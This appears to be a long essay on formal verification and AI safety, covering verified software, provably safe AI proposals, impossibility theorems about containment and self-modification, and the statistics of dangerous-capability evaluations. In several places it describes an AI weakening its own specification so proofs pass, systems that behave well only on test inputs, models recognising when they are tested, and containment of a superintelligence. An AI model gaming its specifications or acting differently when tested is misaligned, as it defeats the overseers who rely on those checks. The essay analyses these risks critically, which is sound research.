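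### What verified software achieved

Later projects did finish their proofs. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Sydney announced a formal proof that the code of seL4, an operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. A kernel is the part of a system that controls what every other program can access. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, for about 8,700 lines of C, and took around 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects before they began checking the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. In a later American defence project, professional hackers who already controlled one part of an unmanned helicopter's computer couldn't reach the flight controls, because seL4 kept the parts separate.

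The prediction that the message would never read "VERIFIED" was therefore wrong, at least for systems of this size. But according to Paulson, the developers still test the code that was assumed correct in the proof, the configurations the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether the specification is what they meant.

CompCert, a compiler by Xavier Leroy and colleagues, was compared more directly with its rivals. A compiler translates a program into instructions for a machine. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs, and ran each program through several compilers. If two compiled versions gave different results, at least one compiler was wrong. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 new bugs, including some in every compiler they tried. A reader's comment under Lipton's essay quotes their finding that, after about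 six years of computing time searching, CompCert's verified middle section had shown none of the errors they had found in all the other compilers.

They did find errors in CompCert's unverified parts. One came from the description of the PowerPC chip, which omitted the limit on the size of numbers that certain instructions accept. As a result, CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the real chip doesn't have, even though the proof was correct.

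The most systematic evidence comes from Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington, who in 2017 examined three verified distributed systems, programs that keep several computers in agreement. They found 16 bugs:

- 11 were in the code that connects the verified program to the operating system and the network, mostly because that code relied on false assumptions.
- 3 were in the specifications.
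- 2 were in the verification tools, which could report success after the prover had crashed.

They found no bugs in the verified protocols themselves. All 16 were either in the tools or at the places Cohn had pointed to, where a description has to match what people intended or how a machine behaves. This is a very good result for proof, but it also shows that a "verified" system can still have bugs.

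### Tegmark and Omohundro's plan

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to use AI to supply the labour that made seL4 so expensive. They divide the work into four steps:

1. A neural network learns how to do some task.
2. People write the specification, with help from AI.
3. AI writes ordinary code for the task, either directly or by working out what algorithm the trained network uses.
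4. AI writes a formal proof that the code meets the specification, and a simple checker confirms it.

The system people finally use would therefore usually be traditional software rather than a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro think networks owe their power to how well they learn, so once a network has found a good algorithm, traditional software could run it just as well. This is a big assumption, because a language model may not contain anything much simpler than itself that does the same job.

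They would enforce all this with chips that run only code with a valid proof, and with similar locks on drones and DNA-synthesis machines. A terrorist group that wanted to use AI to make a virus would be stopped at several points, because the design software, the computers running it and the synthesis machine would each require a proof of safety. They compare this to drug regulation. The comparison is fair in that both put the burden of showing safety on the developer, but the FDA accepts evidence from trials in patients rather than requiring a formal proof.

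Their title calls this "the only path to controllable AGI", AGI being AI that matches people across the board. The argument goes roughly:

1. By a theorem of Gödel's (his completeness theorem, not the incompleteness theorems), a statement that is true in every model of some axioms has a proof from them.
2. A computer has finitely many states. So if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it.
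3. A sufficiently capable AI may find that way, and a malicious one would use it.

I don't think step 3 follows as strongly as Tegmark and Omohundro need, because a weakness can exist without anyone being able to find it. No proof can rule out somebody guessing a 128-bit encryption key at the first attempt, but the chance is about 1 in 3 × 10³⁸, and intelligence doesn't improve it. Tegmark and Omohundro do list proofs of bounds on probability among the problems they want solved, which would cover this case.

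They also somewhat underestimate how hard it is to write specifications. They think it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but that specification would not exclude an intruder who tricks an employee out of a password, because the intruder would then have valid credentials.

### The world model, the specification and the verifier

David Dalrymple and colleagues, Tegmark and Omohundro among them, put forward a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by three components. McCarthy's landing program shows what each would do:

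| Component | Takes in | Produces | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The program's instructions and the situation at the airport | What may happen next, possibly with probabilities | It leaves out a glider with no radio |
| Safety specification | A possible course of events | A verdict on whether it is acceptable | It forbids collisions but lets aircraft circle until they run out of fuel |
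| Verifier | The program, the world model and the specification | A proof, or an upper bound on the chance of a violation | It has a bug, or it finds no proof for a program that is in fact safe |

The guarantee is that the system meets the specification *with respect to the world model*. This is McCarthy's proof within a theory, except that the framework also allows several models, or probabilities over models, when people aren't sure which one is right.

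A guarantee of this kind could work even for an AI that nobody understands. The AI would propose an action together with a proof that the action is safe, and a verifier would check only the proof. This is much easier than proving that the AI always behaves well, because it concerns one concrete proposal. The verifier still needs a model that predicts what the action will do.

### Bounding what a neural network can output

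Where the AI stays a neural network, the verifier sometimes has to reason about the network itself. A small example shows how. Take a network with one input *x* and two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted input and outputs zero if the result is negative:

> *h*₁ = max(0, *x*)
> *h*₂ = max(0, 2*x* − 2)
> output *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂

Suppose *x* can be anything from 0 to 2, and the specification requires *y* never to exceed 1.5. Three methods cover every value of *x* at once:

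1. **Intervals.** Over this range *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2, and so does *h*₂. So *y* lies between −2 and 2. This is true but too loose, and the checker has to answer "don't know". It has ignored the fact that *h*₁ and *h*₂ depend on the same *x*.
2. **Cases.** If *x* ≤ 1, the second neuron is off and *y* = *x*, which is at most 1. If *x* ≥ 1, both are on and *y* = *x* − (2*x* − 2) = 2 − *x*, which is again at most 1. The specification holds.
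3. **Straight lines.** For any number *z*, max(0, *z*) is at least *z*/2. So *h*₂ is at least *x* − 1, and *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 1) = 1. The specification holds, and we didn't need any cases.

Splitting into cases always works eventually, but *n* neurons can require up to 2*ⁿ* cases, which is far too many to check when *n* is 300. Modern tools therefore bound neurons with straight lines first and split only those where the bound is too loose.

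In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of neural networks for a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Each network had 300 neurons and five inputs. One property was that, when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for the advice to carry on stays within a fixed bound. By 2023 the yearly competition for verification tools included an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The property to be verified was that the network gives one particular picture the same label when some of its pixels change slightly.

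The largest openly released language models have around a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many. Specifying what to prove may be a bigger problem than size. We can formally state that a label stays the same for all pictures near a given one, but a network can satisfy that property and still give the wrong label. Nobody can formally specify what it means for the label to be right for every picture of a pedestrian, let alone for an answer to be honest.

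Some work has followed Tegmark and Omohundro's suggestion of proving things about a network by first understanding how it works. In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of very small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest of a few numbers. They tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network. They also found that small unexplained errors in different parts of the network added up and spoiled the bounds. This is a discouraging sign for proofs about larger networks, which have many more parts that nobody can explain.

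### Dickson's objections

In August 2024 Andrew Dickson published *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, probably the most useful criticism from a practical point of view. He doesn't dispute that proofs about software work. His objections concern the physical world:

- A proof is about symbols, so a guarantee about physical behaviour is only as good as the model behind it.
- The threats people worry about most involve things like human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in anything like the detail a proof would need.
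- Even a perfect model needs accurate data about the present state of things, and for a body or a city we can't collect it.
- Better AI won't remove these obstacles soon, since they come largely from missing measurements and not from missing proofs.
- Nobody can check a physical machine by checking a document. Someone has to inspect the machine, and keep inspecting it.

The DNA machine that requires a proof of safety is a good test of proposals for provably safe AI. To prove that a new sequence is harmless to people, we would need to predict what it does inside a human body, and biologists are very far from being able to do that.

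*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a partial answer. It asks only for a model of the world detailed enough for the specification at hand, and where possible one that errs on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen. The landing program can leave enough space for anything the pilot's aircraft is physically capable of, without a prediction of what the pilot will do. Similarly, a DNA machine could refuse everything that isn't on an approved list, and proving that it does so would require no biology.

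I find this convincing where caution has few drawbacks. But a list of approved sequences would block a lot of legitimate research, and somebody would still have to decide what goes on it. There's also no obvious cautious model of what a persuasive chatbot might do to its users, except one in which it may do anything, and no chatbot would pass under that model.

On the question of inspection, Tegmark and Omohundro propose devices that detect tampering and erase their own cryptographic keys. But they list as open research problems provable tamper detection, provably valid sensors and a way to bound the errors in hardware models. They therefore disagree with Dickson more about how soon the situation will change than about what can be done now.

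### The Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public funder of risky research, put Dalrymple in charge of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme based on his ideas. The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, AI trained to use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy and transport. A "gatekeeper" built with the tools would check what an AI proposed to do before the AI could act.

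In late 2025 the agency dropped its plan to fund a separate organisation to develop the specialised AI. General-purpose models were improving so quickly that it made more sense to expand the tools and let those models use them. This seems sensible to me, since the market was going to supply the AI anyway. It also suggests that the difficulty lies in describing the world and what we want from it, which is the work the programme's tools are now meant to support. The programme has not produced a guaranteed safe version of a frontier model.

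### What cheap proofs change

A proof on the scale of seL4's used to take a team years, but AI models have now formalised even the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in little over a day. Proofs about programs differ from proofs about numbers and are usually longer and more tedious, but machines can do tedious work. Aktagon's *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (2026) adds a reason to want proofs about programs: AI agents now write a lot of code that no person fully understands, so people need some other reason to trust it.

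Several of the objections from 1979 look much weaker as a result. Nobody needs to read a 20,000-line proof if a small, well-tested checker accepts it. If a programmer changes a line of code, an AI can try to repair the proof overnight. The complaint that verification is too expensive for ordinary software may soon be out of date. I expect the largest gains in security, where a flaw in ordinary code can be disastrous and the specification is often short.

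Getting from what people want to a written specification is still an informal step. The complaint about independence has, if anything, become more serious, because an AI that writes the program, the proof and the specification can make the proof easier by weakening the specification, intentionally or not. The paper on Lech's conjecture whose Lean code proved only a corollary shows how easy it is to miss a weakened specification.

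A strong prover can also satisfy a specification in ways the specification's author never thought of. For example, if a landing program is required only to keep two aircraft from being on the runway at the same time, the easiest program to prove correct is one that never lets any aircraft land.

Proofs that are easy to produce help a little here, because people can use them to test a specification before relying on it. They can ask an AI for the most absurd program that meets the specification, or for proofs of ten things that ought to follow from it. If the program that never lands anybody meets the specification, the specification is missing something. These tests can find omissions that somebody thinks to look for or that look absurd once they turn up, but they won't find a harm that nobody has imagined.

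Faster provers help less with the world model. Suppose a verifier proves that, as long as pilots obey, the chance of a collision is below one in a billion per landing. If the records show 3,000 landings and no disobedience, the true rate of disobedience could still be about 1 in 1,000, by the 3/*n* rule. The chance of a collision is at most the sum of the two figures, so we can claim only that it is below about 1 in 1,000. To lower that bound, someone could observe three billion landings without disobedience or redesign the system so that a disobedient pilot does no harm, and a faster prover helps only with the redesign.

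## Impossibility theorems about AI safety, 2013–2026

While some researchers planned provably safe AI, others tried to prove that it was impossible. Most of their theorems adapt the results of Gödel, Turing and Rice, and most are correct. Mistakes usually arise when someone draws a conclusion about the AI systems people build from a proof that no single algorithm can do a given task for every program.

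### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied an AI that approves the construction of successors very similar to itself. In the simplest version, the AI acts only after proving, in some formal system *F*, that the action is safe. Before it can build a more capable successor that follows the same rule with the same *F*, it must prove that doing so is safe.

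A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 gets in the way. If *F* proves "if *F* has a proof of *P*, then *P*", then *F* already proves *P* itself. This follows quickly from Gödel's second theorem:

1. Suppose *F* proves "if *F* has a proof of *P*, then *P*".
2. Add the negation of *P* to *F* as an axiom. The enlarged system proves that *F* has no proof of *P*.
3. *F* has a proof of *P* exactly when adding the negation of *P* leads to a contradiction. So the enlarged system has just proved its own consistency.
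4. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that. The negation of *P* therefore contradicts *F*, which means that *F* proves *P*.

The AI can't predict what its successor will do, because if it could, it wouldn't need a successor. It knows only that the successor will take an action if *F* proves the action safe. To approve the successor, it needs the general principle that whatever *F* proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, *F* proves this principle only for actions it already proves safe, so the AI would have to check every action in advance. As *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes, the AI can therefore prove its successor's system consistent only if that system is weaker than its own. An AI could start with ten extra layers of axioms, each asserting that the layers below are sound, but every generation would use up one layer.

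In a later online debate, a critic proposed requiring a proof of safety for each modification, and accepted losing those that are safe but unprovable. *Here's a concrete way you could try to get stable self-modification* replies that the research on Löb's theorem started from this rule. Losing a few exotic modifications would be tolerable, but under this rule the AI can't approve even a successor that reasons exactly as it does.

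Several papers propose ways around this obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act. The successor gives its proofs to the first AI, which checks each one before acting. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that the standard logics of knowledge and belief face the same obstacle, and offers two that avoid it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. They prove that, under certain conditions, an AI that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers to modify itself. One of their proofs assumes that the AI's decisions at different moments never work against each other, which they admit is "bold and unjustifiable".

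The obstacle applies to an AI that acts only on proofs in one fixed system, but no frontier model works that way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* objected in 2014 that AI owed its recent successes to statistical learning rather than logic. People checking the successor from outside can also use a system stronger than *F*, as Gentzen did when he proved arithmetic consistent.

### Containing a superintelligence

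In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no program can decide, for every program *R* and data *D*, whether running *R* on *D* will harm humans. The proof, which already appears in a 2016 version of the paper, uses the same trick as the password checker described earlier, with "harm humans" in place of "print the password".

To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence will include a program that can run anything a universal Turing machine can. Predicting what it will do would mean predicting what every program does, and they conclude that strict containment is impossible. The press releases were less careful. Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines* explains that "no single algorithm" can determine whether an AI would cause harm, but its title doesn't convey this.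 IMDEA Networks' *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* says only that the researchers had shown that control is impossible.

CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, replied within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is perfectly predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers study particular programs and could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which holds that advanced AI is uncontainable, acknowledges that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

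CSER is right about the theorem, but its remedy looks more burdensome than it did in 2021 because AI agents now spend much of their time writing and running new code. A program can be contained without predicting what it will do. For example, the proofs about the seL4 kernel, a system that kept hackers out of a helicopter's flight controls, hold whatever programs run on top of it. Containment doesn't prevent harm from outputs that people choose to let out, such as bad advice or faulty code. CSER also accepts that a complex program can be unpredictable in practice and considers this a serious source of risk.

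### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept the undecidability result and propose to design around it. They define a judge function that takes an AI system's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned if the function returns "true" for every input. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide this for arbitrary systems. But a simple neural network does a fixed amount of computation on inputs of a fixed length of *L* bits, so somebody could in principle run it on all 2*ᴸ* inputs and check each output with the judge function.

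A message of 600 characters takes about 4,800 bits, which allows roughly 10¹⁴⁴⁵ different inputs, so Melo and colleagues prefer to filter outputs as the system runs:

1. Run the system on the input it has received.
2. If the judge approves the output, release it.
3. If not, release a stock output that the judge is known to approve, such as a refusal.

The filtered system always satisfies the judge, without any proof about the network. But the filter works only if the system finishes, and a language model that an agent program calls repeatedly may never finish. Melo and colleagues therefore propose requiring every system to reach one of a small number of final states within a limited number of steps. They suggest about 32, few enough for specialists to examine each one.

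Knowing that a program always halts doesn't make its alignment decidable. For any machine *T*, we can write a program that receives a number *n*, runs *T* for *n* steps, and outputs something harmful if *T* has stopped by then. This program always halts, but it has a harmful output for some *n* if and only if *T* halts, so no algorithm can decide for every program of this kind whether it is harmless. The claim by Melo and colleagues that deciding halting makes other properties decidable therefore also requires a limit on input length, as in their neural network example.

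They acknowledge that halting doesn't make a system aligned, and that the main difficulty in practice is writing the judge. A judge for legal chess moves is easy to write, but one for medical advice would need a specification containing more medical knowledge than anyone has ever put into one.

### How "safety" became "accuracy"

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved that no AI system can have all three of the properties in their title. They defined them as follows:

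- A system is **safe** if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- It is **trusted** if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an **AGI** if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

The simplest version of the proof assumes a system *A* that always gives an answer, and it reuses the argument about halting checkers that may answer "don't know". A program *G* runs *A* on the question of whether *G* eventually stops, and loops forever only if *A* answers "stops". That answer would be false, so a safe *A* can't give it, and *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* to be safe can therefore prove that *G* stops, even though *A* can't give that answer.

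Panigrahy and Sharan also prove a version with a time limit, so the result doesn't depend on unlimited computing. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program for which *A* must answer "don't know" unless *A* itself runs for nearly *T* steps. Yet anyone who trusts *A* can give a short proof that the program runs for longer than *T* steps. Even if the system can give probabilities, and these are always within 0.25 of the truth, it always abstains on some program that stops with probability at least 0.99.

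*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, published in 2026, is a new version of the 2025 paper. It replaces "safety" with "accuracy" and "AGI" with "human-level reasoning" but keeps the same central argument. The new terms fit the theorem much better, because under the 2025 definition a system that correctly explains how to make nerve gas is safe, and so is one that answers "don't know" to everything. The theorem implies only that an accurate system sometimes has to abstain, but readers of the first title could easily conclude that a safe AGI is impossible.

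The name "human-level" is strange because no human could meet the standard. Suppose Alice never says anything false. She can't assert "Alice will never assert this sentence", because asserting it would make it false. Others who trust her can see that it's true and say so. By this standard, an accurate and trusted Alice falls short of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and accept that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They add that training *A* to recognise *G* only produces a new system with a new *G*.

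### Systems that rewrite themselves

A proof that an AI system is safe today may not apply after the system changes its own code. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) covers systems both before and after such a change.

For a fixed system, the paper combines Rice's and Gödel's theorems with Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 result that no algorithm can decide, for every statement in a certain logical language, whether the statement holds in all finite structures. This again follows from the halting problem. The complete run of a machine that halts is a finite structure, so the statement "this is not a complete run of machine *T*" holds in all finite structures exactly when *T* never halts. Gumbau Mezquita uses this result against Melo and colleagues, arguing that even if every machine is finite, no algorithm can certify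 safety across all possible finite hardware. That's true, but a developer needs a certificate only for the hardware in use.

For a changing system, the paper considers a modification rule, an algorithm that turns each program into its next version. The rule has to meet three conditions:

- What the new version does depends only on what the old one did, and not on how its code was written.
- The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe.
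- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.

Then no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status. This follows from Rice's theorem, because whether the rule preserves a program's safety status is itself a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

From this Gumbau Mezquita concludes that "only Narrow AI can be certified safe forever", meaning systems that have stopped changing what they do. This doesn't follow. Suppose a program is safe if it always outputs a non-negative whole number, and the rule adds 2 to every even output and replaces every odd output with −1. The rule meets all three conditions, since it makes the program that always outputs 1 unsafe and leaves a silent program silent. But if we start with the program that always outputs 0, the later versions output 2,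 then 4, then 6. They never stop changing, and we can prove them all safe because adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. The paper's own example of a suitable rule makes every safe program unsafe, so nobody needs an algorithm to predict its effect on a safe one.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another can't settle the matter, since an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. Proofs are an exception, because checking a proof takes much less work than finding one. In November 2026, Lean's small kernel checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that no person had read.

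The result about testing is stronger. For any verifier that checks only finitely many outputs and picks its test inputs by a known rule, Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of systems that behave well on those inputs and badly on all others, so the verifier approves every one. This construction is less far-fetched than most in the field because models can now often tell when someone is testing them, though nobody expects a system to develop this way by accident. A verifier that reads the program avoids the problem, as in the earlier proof about remainders, which covered infinitely many inputs without testing any.

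### What remains hard when systems are finite

Undecidability affects only questions about unlimited memory, running time or inputs. A real neural network with inputs of limited length is finite, so a computer could in principle answer any precise question about its outputs. Such questions can still be intractable, meaning the computation could take longer than anyone can wait.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues, who verified the collision-avoidance networks, also proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can confirm quickly. Here a solution is an input that makes the network break its specification, and running the network once on that input confirms it. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in the sense that a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in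 NP.

Checking a network is this hard because networks can encode logic puzzles. Take a tiny puzzle with two statements, *a* and *b*, at least one of which must be true and at least one false. Let *a* and *b* be inputs between 0 (false) and 1 (true):

> *c*₁ = 1 − max(0, 1 − *a* − *b*)
> *c*₂ = 1 − max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)
> output *y* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ − *p*(*a*) − *p*(*b*), where *p*(*z*) = *z* − max(0, 2*z* − 1)

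Neither *c*₁ nor *c*₂ exceeds 1. The penalty *p*(*z*) is zero if *z* is 0 or 1 and positive in between. So *y* never exceeds 2, and it reaches 2 only if both inputs are 0 or 1 and both conditions hold, for example at *a* = 1, *b* = 0. If the specification requires *y* to stay below 2, the network meets it if and only if the puzzle has no solution. The same method works for puzzles with thousands of statements, so a fast checker for networks would also solve those quickly.

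Most computer scientists think that no fast method exists for solving NP-complete problems, but nobody has proved it. This conjecture, P ≠ NP, is still open as of December 2026, and anyone who reads "NP-complete" as "intractable" is assuming it. Some results don't need the assumption. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Pascal Bergsträßer and colleagues that checking simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer is EXPSPACE-complete. Complexity theorists have proved that EXPSPACE-complete problems have no fast general method.

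These results describe the worst case. Verification tools went from handling networks with 300 neurons to networks with 138 million parameters in six years, even though the problem is NP-complete. Most networks that people want to check don't encode a hard instance of the problem, but nobody can be sure of that beforehand.

Limited computing power also affects filters. Großmann cites Sarah Ball and colleagues, who in 2026 constructed language models for which no efficient filter can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Ordinary encryption roughly illustrates how this could happen. If a user sends a coded request that the model can decode but the filter can't, the filter can't tell whether the request is harmful. It can refuse everything it can't decode, but then it also blocks harmless users with unusual files.

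### No correct specification

Even with a computer that could solve the halting problem in a second, someone would still have to specify what it should check. Großmann divides the difficulty of specifying this into three parts. People disagree about what an AI should aim for. Even when they agree, it's hard to find out what they want and what an action will lead to. What they want also changes over time, partly because of the AI systems they use.

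In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind, which seems harmless. Later, a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and someone could now use the same help to do harm. No specification written before the pathogen appeared could have mentioned it.

That is a good reason to keep revising specifications, but some remain useful. "This program never sends data outside the company's network" will mean much the same next year. "This program never helps anyone to cause harm" is far more important, but nobody knows how to specify it precisely. No theorem rules out such a specification, but faster computers and better verifiers won't supply one.

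### Claims that go further than their premises

The most sweeping claims come from Yao (2025), in *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*. A universal approximator is a type of system, such as a neural network, that can come as close as we like to any continuous function if we make it large enough. Yao claims that every useful one must contain a dense set of catastrophic failures, and compares perfect alignment to a perpetual motion machine. The argument has at least four faults:

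- It treats the boundaries where a neuron switches on or off as the places where catastrophes occur. At such a boundary the slope changes, but the output doesn't jump. The two-neuron network in the previous section had one at *x* = 1, and we could still prove that its output never exceeds 1.5.
- It moves from what networks *can* approximate to what each of them *must* do. By that reasoning, a typewriter that can produce any sentence must produce libels.
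- It cites a theorem by Hassler Whitney as showing that almost every smooth function is full of singularities. Whitney's result for maps of the plane is closer to the opposite: typical ones have folds along curves and cusps at isolated points, and are well behaved everywhere else.
- Its formula gives a maximum safe size of about 0.00003, measured in neurons or parameters. A network with one neuron that always outputs zero would be more than 30,000 times too large.

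Yao has some evidence, since researchers can usually find tiny changes to a picture that make an image classifier mislabel it. This shows that present networks are fragile, but not that every possible network has to be. Yao also concedes that networks are useful in practice, because ordinary inputs rarely trigger the failures.

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, has a sounder starting point. One of its results is that verifying safety is coNP-complete for sufficiently flexible systems. This is the counterpart of NP-completeness for the question of whether a system has no violations, rather than whether it has one. The paper states that it assumes highly flexible systems and considers the worst case. But it concludes that no system can be both AI and "safety-critical" in the engineering sense, because engineers would have to list every way it could fail. However, Katz and colleagues had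 already proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks for whole ranges of inputs without listing failures.

### Ways round the theorems

Each theorem rules out a particular combination of demands, so engineers can escape it by giving one of them up. Take an AI that proposes updates to its own code:

| Way round | Rule for updates | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the design | The AI may choose only from a list of changes that people have already verified | It can't make an improvement that nobody thought of |
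| Use a sound checker | The AI may propose anything, but installs only what the checker approves | The checker rejects some safe updates |
| Require a proof | The AI must supply a proof with each update, and a small program checks it | The AI has to find the proof, the old version runs in the meantime, and safe updates without a manageable proof are lost |
| Settle for probabilities | The AI installs an update if tests show that it is very likely to be safe | Some unsafe updates get through |

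No theorem establishes how many safe updates a sound checker will reject. If it rejects nearly all of them, the AI stays safe but stops improving, and its developer will be tempted to switch the checker off. Requiring proofs of safety shifts the work to the AI, which is attractive now that AI models are good at writing proofs. But if NP and coNP are different, as most complexity theorists believe, some safe networks have no short proof of safety.

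Gumbau Mezquita objects that a check repeated after every change is not, in general, guaranteed to succeed. If the checker is sound, a failed check holds up progress but does not reduce safety, because the old version stays in place until a new one passes.

Probabilistic guarantees are the easiest to obtain, but they weaken the most over a long series of changes. Suppose that each update the tests approve has a 99.9% chance of being safe. If the risks are independent, the chance that 1,000 updates are all safe is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If we don't know how the risks are related, we can't guarantee that this chance is above zero, because 1,000 risks of 0.1% can add up to 100%.

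None of the four helps if the specification is wrong, because the updates would then be safe only as the specification defines safety.

### Worst cases and general certification

In November 2026 Großmann defended the use of worst-case theorems against the usual objection that real systems aren't worst cases. Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. But people who talk about solving alignment want a general guarantee, which must also hold in rare and difficult cases. Even a tiny failure rate can produce many failures when people use a system millions of times.

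This argument confuses two meanings of "general". A guarantee can be general because it covers every *input* to one system, as the proof about remainders covers every pair of numbers. A certification procedure is general if it works for every *system*. The theorems rule out only a perfect certification procedure for all systems, and their worst cases are difficult systems rather than rare situations that one system might encounter. A regulator can do without such a procedure by refusing any system that nobody has proved safe, just as the FDA must refuse a drug if its tests don't show that it is safe.

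Großmann's conclusion holds up better for the models that companies sell now. Their developers train a network first and look for evidence of safety afterwards, so they have no control over how hard it is to verify. There is no reason to expect that a trillion-parameter network trained without any thought of verification will be easy to verify. A regulator who demanded a proof of safe behaviour today would have to refuse every frontier model. Developers could respond by building systems that are easier to check, but they would probably have to give up some of the capability that makes frontier models worth selling.

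## The evidence AI companies offer for safety, 2023–2026

No company can yet prove that a frontier model behaves safely, so companies test their models and argue from the results. In March 2023, OpenAI reported that preliminary tests had found GPT-4 ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. The group that ran those tests later became METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. The group had not trained GPT-4 for the task, so a tester who did might have got further.

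In late 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI each published rules that require stronger protections once a model crosses certain danger thresholds. A company could then use results like this to show that its model was below a threshold and release it without those protections.

### From "no failures" to "no danger"

Suppose a tester gives a model 500 opportunities to help with a cyberattack, and the model never does. By the 3/*n* rule, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/500, or 0.6%. If people use the model a million times in similar situations, it could still fail up to about 6,000 times.

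Even this modest bound holds only if the trials are independent. If the tester ran 50 scenarios ten times each, and the model always responds the same way to a given scenario, the 500 trials contain only 50 separate results. The bound then rises to about 6%, or 60,000 failures in a million uses. The trials also have to resemble real use, and attackers may send requests unlike the ones tested.

In a paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat the problem as a formal hypothesis test. With a safety threshold of 1%, it works like this:

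1. Assume that the model succeeds at the dangerous task exactly 1% of the time.
2. Calculate the chance that it would then succeed as rarely as it did in the trials, or more rarely.
3. If that chance is 5% or less, conclude that the true rate is below 1%.

To conclude with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tester needs 299 trials if the model never succeeds, 473 if it succeeds once, and 628 if it succeeds twice. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 37% chance of never succeeding in 100 trials, so no result from 100 trials could support that conclusion. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their methods to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the policy claims based on them.

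Small tests can also fail safe models. A model with a true rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the threshold, has a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 299 trials and so failing the test. A developer who wants to clear such a model reliably has to run more trials. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer a procedure that stops as soon as the results are clear enough, which needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

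If a company tests ten dangerous capabilities separately and each test has a 5% chance of a false all-clear, the chance of at least one false all-clear can reach 40%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by ten, which raises the number of trials without a success needed for each capability from 299 to 528.

Statistics can't establish whether a test used the right tasks. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart argued that developers should have to state and defend the assumptions behind an evaluation, such as that the developer has thought of all the serious threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the real danger, and that the testers got the best performance the model is capable of. They thought developers could not yet justify many of their assumptions. They wanted regulators to halt development when a developer can't justify them, just as when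 a test reveals an unacceptable danger.

Sometimes the tasks are too easy to show the limit of a model's abilities. In June 2026 METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find that limit quickly. The model solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved before, and METR could not put an upper bound on what it could do. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgment on the trend across earlier models, some mistakes in following difficult instructions, and a little extra information from Anthropic.

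### Models that recognise tests

All of these bounds assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a simple human baseline. Models have improved a great deal since then.

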